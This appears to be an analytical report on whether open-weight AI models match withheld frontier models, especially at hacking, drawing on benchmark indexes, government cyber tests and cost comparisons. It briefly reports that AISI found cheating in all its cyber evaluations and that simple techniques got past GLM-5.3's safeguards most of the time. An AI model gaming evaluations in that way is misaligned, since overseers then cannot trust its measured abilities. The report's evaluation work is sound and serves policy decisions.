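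The lag also depends on which groups of models are compared. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That is longer than the 3-month lag it found for open models. One reason is that Meta's Llama models were open but American, so they shortened only the lag for open models.

Newer measurements of the lag are mostly at the longer end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models were about 7 months behind. On Epoch's separate index of cyber skills, the lag was 6 to 7 months in October.

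### Public tests and private ones

Researchers can also measure the lag on individual benchmarks instead of indexes. For each score level, they record the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. In about 110 such measurements across 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

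The most obvious explanation is contamination. Public test questions and answers spread across the web, where developers collect training data, so a model can end up being trained on the test. Its score then partly measures memorization. This can happen without the developer intending it, but some developers filter their data more carefully than others.

Tuning to the test is harder to rule out, because a developer can raise a model's score without using the benchmark's questions, by training it on practice tasks that closely resemble them. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, a newsletter essay (Lambert, 2026), describes a market for these tasks. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new ones, and companies a step behind, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese developers to keep up on any benchmark that practice tasks can imitate.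 He also thinks they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American leaders do, because they want to look close behind, but he rejects the idea that their models are only good at tests.

Within software engineering, CAISI found a wider gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. The gap grew from 5 points to 16, though some of that increase may come from PortBench being a harder or simply different test.

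The figure from private tests also has weaknesses. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. All the abstract reasoning tests are also private, so the 8 to 10 months may partly reflect the subject being tested. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private set of maths problems, which could have raised its models' scores and made open models look further behind. Even so, Epoch reached a similar conclusion in its May analysis, warning that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that its 4-month estimate may understate the gap.

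The private figure is safer to use for a parity decision. Attackers face software that nobody has turned into a practice set, and a model that has mostly learned the test will do worse against that software.

### Tests that everyone passes

An open model can score as well as a much stronger one because the test is too easy for both. CAISI ran four models on problems from a Princeton maths competition. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95%, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored 93%. Since even the small model does almost as well as the leaders, a tie on this benchmark is not evidence that two models are equally capable.

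Across all nine benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek's.

Saturated tests are especially misleading in a plain average. GPT-5.5 scored 34 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench, but the gaps on CAISI's three maths tests were only 0, 3 and 3 points. The average gap across the four tests is 10 points. Adding more easy benchmarks could make the two models appear nearly equal.

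Epoch's formula handles this better because it accounts for scores flattening near the top. On ARC-AGI, moving from 145 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 48% to 72%. Moving from 160 to 165 raises it only from about 96% to 98%, so a small difference in score there can still count as a large difference in ability. But the formula can't recover information missing from the scores, and this close to the ceiling, a few badly written questions could account for the whole difference.

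### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The student learns the teacher's way of answering with a small fraction of the effort needed to develop it independently. This can produce real ability, so distillation alone is no reason to discount a score. But the student learns best what the teacher's outputs demonstrate, and the developer of a withheld model tries to keep its most dangerous skills out of those outputs. A student trained on the public Fable models would see plenty of good programming but very little exploit-writing, which Fable's safeguards block.

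Something like this may have happened with Kimi K3. It scores close to the leading closed models on general tests, but British and American government testers found it far behind them on offensive hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason. The evidence is thin, and Lambert thinks people give distillation too much credit for Chinese progress and training environments too little.

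### Each benchmark belongs to its era

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, argue that it is a mistake to measure all models with one set of benchmarks. They say people design a benchmark to distinguish the models of the day, developers raise their scores until it saturates, and everyone moves on. They divide the history of language models into three eras, of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and choose different tests for each.

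The older scores give them some support. The Artificial Analysis index uses today's hard tests, so models from 2023 all score near the bottom and their order is partly noise. In yaroslavvb's calculation, a small model called Solar Mini ranked above plainly stronger open models and had to be removed by hand.

For each era, Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the closed model that first defined it. In the reasoning era, this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The researchers conclude that the time halves with each era.

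The claim depends on three eras and on the choice of starting model in each. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the agentic tests, and open models took 6 months to pass it. Using it as the starting model would make the last fall in the lag much smaller than a halving. But on the 17 benchmarks individually, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Neither trend can be relied on to continue.

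The idea of eras is more useful than the trend. Open models catch up on the skills that one era's benchmarks measure, while closed developers move on to skills that popular benchmarks do not yet measure. Lambert estimates that this shift happens every 12 to 18 months. A developer withholds a model because it can do something new, so the tests that justified the decision will usually be newer than those in a general index. Kimi K3 is 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index but scores above it on the agentic tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, though SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

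### Models that have no score

An index can only rank models that somebody has tested. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about the model's ability. Epoch's September data include Claude Fable 5 but no Mythos model. Epoch's "frontier" is the best model with enough public results, and Epoch acknowledges that leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

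The missing models also affect the dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, two months after it announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Fable 5, the frontier reached that level at least two months before the index recorded it, and any lag counted from Fable 5 is at least two months too short. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training even earlier, in mid-February, 114 days before the Fable release.

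Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of reading notes on Epoch's work, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two is weak, and nobody can directly compare a Mythos score on Anthropic's index with an open model's score on Epoch's.

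Developers could solve much of this problem at little expense by letting an outside tester run a withheld model on enough of Epoch's benchmarks to give it a public score. The score would show how far open models trail the withheld model in general ability, but not in the skill that led to its restriction.

### What an index is good for

A parity decision should use indexes. They take little work to produce because they mostly reuse existing results. Epoch AI can update its index within weeks of a release, while a careful test of hazardous skills needs specialists and secure facilities. Epoch's data and code are public, so anyone can check a claimed lag or recalculate it under a stricter rule. An index can also compare models that never took the same test, as Epoch pointed out when it launched its own.

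A broad index is also harder to game than any one benchmark. A developer can tune a model to two or three tests and publish only those results. Doing the same for 41 tests, some of them private, would take far more work, and by then the model would probably be good at many things. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked 2 months behind on the tests its developer selected and more than 8 months behind on Epoch's index. CAISI used a fixed list of tests and held-out questions and found a lag close to the one on Epoch's index.

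An index is most useful for deciding when to run the expensive tests. A withheld model's developer could commit in advance to testing any open model that comes within, say, 5 index points of it. Under that rule, Kimi K3 would not have been tested in July 2026, because it was 5.2 points behind Fable 5. It would be wiser to use the top of the open model's range, which is only 2.8 points behind. A false alarm would lead to one unnecessary round of testing. The rule still needs an exception for open models fine-tuned for a single dangerous skill, since they could match the withheld model at that skill while scoring far below it on the index.

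## Government cyber tests of open and closed models

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking ability, so hacking tests are the most important comparison. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have both published such tests of leading open models. They can also run closed models that the public can't use, including Mythos Preview. Neither institute set out to test whether open models had caught up, but their results show how much the answer depends on the test and the budget.

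### Seventy short tasks

In its July 2026 study, AISI started with what it calls narrow cyber tasks. Each one tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
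| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model attempted every task five times, for 350 attempts in all, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are short chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. A model's score is its average success rate over all attempts.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the strongest closed models at hacking four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

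GLM-5.2 kept up with its closed rivals at all four levels of difficulty. But the expert level, whose tasks are closest to the skills for which Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, has only eight tasks, so each one changes the score by 12.5 points. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had also already saturated the suite, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, so a tie with them would be little evidence of equal ability.

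### A simulated company network

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks in which experts have planted flaws. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the narrow tasks, and AISI recorded the average number of steps it completed.

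On the cyber range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost 7 months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell much further behind than it had on the narrow tasks, doing worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2's range result but is too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro's.

A narrow task gives the model one problem to solve. On the range, the model also has to decide what to do next, keep track of what it has learned about the network, and notice when an approach has failed. Small weaknesses add up over a long attack. If a model had the same chance of completing each step, and the steps were independent, then:

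chance of finishing = (chance of completing one step)^32

A model that completes each step 99% of the time would finish the attack 72% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish 19% of the time. This is a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry one that fails, but it shows how two models with similar skills can get very different results on a range.

AISI can't tell from step counts alone whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of the task. Irregular, an AI security firm, has tested open models on both short tasks and long scenarios, and its results suggest the second explanation. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 did best on short tasks. It often got through the early stages of the multi-stage scenarios but solved none of them. In *Assessing Kimi K3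 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve one. Irregular concluded that the strongest closed models led more in reliability and efficiency over long operations than in basic security knowledge. GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

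This matters for parity because a harness can make up for some unreliability, for example by storing notes or splitting a long job into short ones. Supplying a skill the model lacks is much harder. An open model that stalls because it loses track of the task may therefore be closer to the withheld model than its score indicates.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. The Last Ones is also easier than many real networks because nobody is defending it and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

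### How far a model gets with a known flaw

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the model's weights, ran them on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the setup. It also switched off system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, on the American models so that refusals would not lower their scores.

One of its tests was ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, not whether the model can find the flaw. The benchmark covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen possible flags mark its progress, from reaching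 the faulty code to making the target run any program the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that the model captured.

CAISI also used CTF-Archive, which has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles with a definite solution). The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
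| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, the closed model that AISI had also found comparable on its narrow tasks. The two institutes got the same four-month lag from different tests, which is reassuring. But GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and 26 points behind on CTF-Archive.

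The ranking of the top models depends on the test. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but scored 16 points lower on ExploitBench. A tester who looked only at CTF-Archive could conclude that GPT-5.5 had caught up, even though it was much weaker at writing exploits.

CAISI gives standard errors of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2 and 1.1 for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Assuming three runs per flaw and treating every flag as independent gives about the same figures. But the flags for one flaw are stages of the same exploit, so a model that misses an early one will often miss the later ones too. If only the 41 flaws counted as independent, the standard errors could be as large as 6 and 8 points. GLM-5.2's 36-point shortfall would still be more than three times the standard error of the difference, so it was clearly weaker. The same test might not show whether a model 10 points behind was weaker.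 All 41 flaws are in one program, so the scores may not carry over to attacks on other software.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2 and the strongest American models. The American score on ExploitBench comes from the charts, as The Decoder reported it.

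| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the American models. Its ExploitBench score of 32% understates the gap because models earn flags for early progress. Taking over a browser requires arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 never achieved. A model that succeeded on 7% of browser flaws like these would fail on all 41 about 5% of the time, so 7% is a reasonable upper limit for Kimi K3. The American models succeeded on about half, a wide enough gap for a 41-task test to rule out parity.

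The comparison has a weakness as a parity test because the institutes reported an average for the American group instead of separate scores for named models. The group scored 76% on ExploitBench, while CAISI had reported 57% for Mythos Preview earlier that month, so either the group included stronger models or the setup had changed. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports, so differences in setup or chance changed its score by about 3 points. The difference between Kimi K3's score and Mythos Preview's earlier one is therefore not a reliable measure of the gap between them.

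The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

### Ten runs and two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Its April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, covered an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development), which finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later checkpoint, which The Decoder reports Anthropic also gave to its partners, finished in 6 of 10. The later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier one had never done.

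Both versions have the same name, so "as good as Mythos Preview on The Last Ones" could mean finishing it in 30% of runs or in 60%. A parity test should use the later version as its reference, since vetted users received that one.

Ten runs are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true rate between 7% and 65%. For 6 of 10, the range is 26% to 88%. Two models that each had a true rate of 45% would differ by three or more runs out of ten about a quarter of the time. The increase from 3 to 6 may therefore be partly luck, although the Cooling Tower result makes it likely that the later version really was stronger.

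Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of its 10 runs, which is not significantly different from the early checkpoint's 3 of 10. Even the difference from 6 of 10 narrowly misses the usual significance threshold on a standard exact test. The average number of steps is more informative because it uses the progress in every run, not only whether the run reached the end.

If an open model and a closed one both finish in 60% of runs, testers would need about 300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of confirming that the open one is less than 10 points worse. At AISI's figure of $85 for a full run of Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 300 runs would cost about $25,000. They would cost perhaps $130,000 for a model priced at five times Opus, as Anthropic said Mythos Preview might be. Those sums are small for a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model. Some of the money should also go toward building other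 test networks, so that the result doesn't depend on one.

Testers must also check the records of successful runs for cheating before counting those runs. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

The date on which open models caught up also depends on how often they must complete The Last Ones. If one complete run is enough, Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview when it was released on 16 July, just over three months after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. If an open model must finish as often as the version of Mythos Preview that partners received, Kimi K3's single completion is weak evidence that it has caught up.

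Closed models now face harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger defences and no planted route through it. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and there were no human defenders. Even so, the result suggests that an open model could match Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and still lack abilities that the newest closed models have.

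### How hard the testers tried

AISI states that it did no special elicitation of the open models, so its results probably understate their maximum ability slightly. "Slightly" is a judgement, because AISI did not publish a comparison with a tuned setup. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on maths problems, scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which only sets out how the model should format its answer. Hacking tasks give testers many more choices, such as how the harness stores what the model has found and when it tells the model to start again.

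Some practitioners made a more specific objection to the Kimi K3 result, arguing that the model uses tokens freely and probably reached the 100-million-token limit while it was still making progress. This is plausible. A limit of 100 million total tokens is less generous than it sounds, because a harness typically sends the model the history of the run again at each step, so most of the tokens in a long run are text the model has already read. AISI's limits are on total tokens, while CAISI's limit on CTF-Archive counts written tokens in full, plus 23% of new input and 2% of all input. Suppose a model writes 1 million tokens and reads 99 million, of which 4 million are new. That run would use 100 million tokens under AISI's limit and 3.9 million under CAISI's.

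The objection about token limits doesn't explain all the results, though. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI limited ExploitBench runs to 300 messages from the model, not to a number of tokens. If the joint evaluation used the same rule, a token limit didn't cause Kimi K3's failure to reach arbitrary code execution, although more messages might have helped. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones for 11 steps and then stalled, and more tokens don't always help a stalled model. The institutes could test the objection by giving Kimi K3 200 or 400 million tokens and publishing its progress at each level.

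Models usually succeed more often when they can use more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling.

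A low token limit can hurt closed models even more than open ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14. Since open models tend to perform like closed models from several months earlier, a low limit may make them look closer to the withheld model than they are. AISI checked the narrow-task comparison using all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens each, and each open model still matched the same closed models. The open models' lag was therefore stable, but their distance from Mythos Preview may not have been.

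### What a better harness can do

A harness can change the result as much as a token limit can. For its study with Irregular, AISI added a tool that condenses a model's earlier work so that the model can keep track of more of it. Without such a tool, a model may be unable to use a bigger token budget. AISI notes that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the harness and how much from the models.

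A Security, an Israeli company, tested seven models in its own harness, which uses four agents to look for flaws in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, both found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so the gap is one flaw. The harness gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate, so the models did less of the planning that long attacks require.

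This is good evidence that open models are useful for finding ordinary flaws in web applications, but much weaker evidence about parity with a withheld model. The five closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test included no Mythos model. A Security also didn't test the models without its harness, so it is unclear whether the harness helped the open models more than the closed ones.

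A parity test should allow a different harness for each model, as long as the testers put similar effort into each, because a shared harness can favour whichever model its designers had in mind. CAISI ran every model in the same basic harness, which makes its results easy to reproduce but doesn't show the most that each model can do.

### What a solved task costs

The open models in AISI's study were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

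These figures come only from tasks that were easy for both models, and a model that is cheap on easy tasks can be expensive on hard ones. Irregular recommends measuring cost per success, which includes the failed attempts:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

A model that costs $85 per run and succeeds in 6 of 10 runs costs about $142 per success. One that costs $46 per run and succeeds in 1 of 10 costs $460 per success, even though each run is cheaper. If a model never succeeds, its cost per success can't be calculated.

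Comparing models at equal cost helps a cheap model only if it sometimes succeeds. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times. If V4-Pro finished The Last Ones in 2% of its runs, it would have a 76% chance of finishing at least once in 71 runs. But a tester who ran it ten times would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that it couldn't do the task. To compare the models at equal cost, testers have to run the cheap one many more times than the expensive one.

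XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, compared the closed models in this way. It found Mythos Preview excellent at finding flaws but not the best value on its benchmarks. According to The Decoder, XBOW found that giving an agent based on GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. So a rival could match the withheld model on some tasks at equal cost, even though it was weaker with the same number of tokens.

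### Equal tokens, equal money or maximum effort

Giving both models the same number of tokens is the easiest rule to apply, but token counts have little to do with what limits an attacker. Token prices vary enormously, and models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. Equal token budgets are useful for comparing how efficiently two models use tokens, but that comparison doesn't establish whether one is as dangerous as the other.

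An equal budget in dollars is closer to the real situation, because criminals and governments both have to pay for computing power. But the withheld model's developer sets its price, and could make an open model look equal by raising it. If Anthropic charged five times the Opus price for Mythos Preview, an open model would get five times as much computing power in the comparison as it would if the prices matched. Testers should therefore use the estimated cost of running the withheld model instead of its list price. Running an open model privately may also cost more or less than the advertised price of a hosted model, because the user pays for hardware.

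Testing at maximum effort means raising the budget until neither model improves. This suits a decision to publish weights, since well-funded attackers could spend a great deal on them, and it avoids some misleading ties. For example, no model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 20 million, no model would have completed it, and an open model would have appeared to match Mythos Preview. However, testers can't be sure they have reached the maximum.

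Testers can plot each model's success rate against the money spent and judge parity at a few budgets fixed in advance. A budget of $100 per target might represent an ordinary criminal, and $10,000 a well-funded group. The open model should be within the parity margin at every budget that matters for the decision. If it matches the withheld model at $100 but not at $10,000, releasing the withheld model would still give well-funded attackers a capability they don't already have.

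The budgets also have to be high enough to show what the strongest models can now do. Help Net Security reports that a typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 and took 43 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. A parity test that stopped at $85 per run, the cost of a full Opus run on The Last Ones, would miss attacks like these, which many criminal groups could easily afford.

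## GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos: equal on one cyber test, far apart on another

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and published its scores on three hacking tests next to those of Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead on one test and far behind on the other two. People could cite these results for or against the claim that open models had caught up, and the argument continued into the autumn, after Z.ai had published the weights and outside testers had run the model.

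### What Z.ai reported

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (showing that a flaw is real) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning a known flaw into an attack) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The Standard noted at the time that nobody had independently verified these figures. Anthropic gives only vetted users access to Mythos 5, so Z.ai probably took its Mythos scores from results others had published instead of running the model itself. If so, the two columns may reflect different harnesses and budgets as well as different models.

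Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, until 28 August, to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. It planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, starting with a small group of partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models.

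The delay gave defenders two weeks, but refusal training was the only safeguard released with the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

### Confirming a flaw and building an attack

On CyberGym, the model receives a program's source code and a short description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes this as vulnerability discovery, but an early analysis of the announcement, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), objects that the benchmark measures something else. The description tells the model roughly what to look for, whereas somebody searching for unknown flaws has no such guide and must also sort real findings from false alarms. According to noze,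 the CyberGym paper reports 759 crashes that yielded only nine confirmed new flaws after people checked them by hand.

CyberGym has about 1,500 flaws, enough to measure small differences. If Z.ai ran all of them, the standard error of the 0.7-point difference is about 1.3 points. GLM-5.3 would then plausibly be at most 1.5 points worse than Mythos 5, so it would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin.

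But the tie may mean that the test no longer separates strong models. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%, so three models from three companies finished within a point of each other. Some of the unsolved tasks may be broken or nearly impossible.

ExploitBench gives a model a flaw and awards credit for each stage it reaches in turning that flaw into an attack. GLM-5.3 scored 23.6 points below Claude Mythos, a gap that would be more than twice the standard error even if only the benchmark's 41 flaws counted as independent. The gap is probably real unless the two teams ran the test very differently.

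GLM-5.3 shows the same weakness on the timed test, where it completed 58% as many tasks as Mythos 5 in two hours and 53% as many in six. In the extra four hours, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 tasks and Mythos 5 another 66. AISI had also found that the strongest models gain most from additional effort, so a tester with a small budget would see a smaller gap than a patient attacker would.

### Who benefits from each skill

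Software maintainers mostly need to know where a flaw is. They can then repair it without building an attack, although a working exploit helps them decide which repairs are urgent. An attacker who knows where the flaw is must still make the program do something useful to them on someone else's computer, despite protections designed to prevent it. Few people can do this, and it can take them weeks.

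An open model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them helps defenders more than it helps most attackers. The exceptions are attackers who already employ exploit writers, such as intelligence services, because new flaws may be what they lack. A model that also builds the exploits helps attackers who have no exploit writers.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, largely because of its ability to develop exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could find complex flaws, but that Anthropic was most concerned about its ability to turn them into partial exploits and combine those into complete attacks. GLM-5.3 was furthest behind Mythos 5 on this skill. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at reviewing code and at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper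 exploitation.

Even so, GLM-5.3 was much better at exploitation than GLM-5.2. Z.ai trained the same base model further, and the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. In about two months, an open model had closed more than half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos 5.

### Earlier claims that open models matched Mythos

People had been claiming parity since April, mostly based on tests of finding flaws. The best-known evidence came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave other models, several of them small and open, the code samples Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview's discoveries.

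All eight models that AISLE tried spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, including GPT-OSS-20b, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. Results were mixed on a second flaw, in the related system OpenBSD. GPT-OSS-120b explained the published attack in a single run and proposed nearly the same fix as the developers, while Qwen3 32B, which had spotted the FreeBSD flaw, wrongly classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

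This is an impressive result for such cheap models, but AISLE had already done part of the work by giving them the relevant code. Mythos Preview had to find the faulty code somewhere in a whole operating system. AISLE's models also only described how an attacker might exploit the flaw, and did not have to build a working exploit.

The original test also had no penalty for false alarms. Every sample contained a flaw, so a model that called all code dangerous would have scored perfectly. When Fort later gave the models the repaired FreeBSD code, only GPT-OSS-120b and, to a limited extent, Qwen3 32B recognised that it was safe. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in every run.

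False alarms matter because most code is fine. If 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw, a model that catches all 10 but also flags 30% of the sound functions would give somebody about 3,000 reports to check, or 300 for each real flaw.

Fort argues that this confirms his point, because the advantage lies in the system that tests and sorts a model's findings. Some of AISLE's results support him. On a harmless piece of code that looks dangerous, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 were right every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one of 13 Anthropic models that clearly got it right. But his argument changes the claim from one about models to one about the systems around them. If those systems provide the advantage, testers should build complete systems, run them on whole programs, and include the effort of checking false alarms in the comparison, which AISLE's study did not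 do.

Vidoc Security published a parallel study using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are closed, so its results are evidence about whether Mythos Preview was unique, but not about whether open models had matched it. Neither study ruled out that Mythos was still better at building usable exploits.

The second claim came from Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools. On 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had performed on par with leading American models in Semgrep's tests and in those of another company, Graphistry. Semgrep had tested only one class of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they ask for.

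SC Media gives the details. GLM-5.2, with only a plain prompt, had an F1 score of 39%, and the best Claude model, Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had 37%. The F1 score combines two measures, and falls when either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a model's reports that are real flaws, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it reports. A model that found half the flaws would have an F1 score of 39% if about a third of its reports were real. So although GLM-5.2 was level with Opus, neither model did very well on the test.

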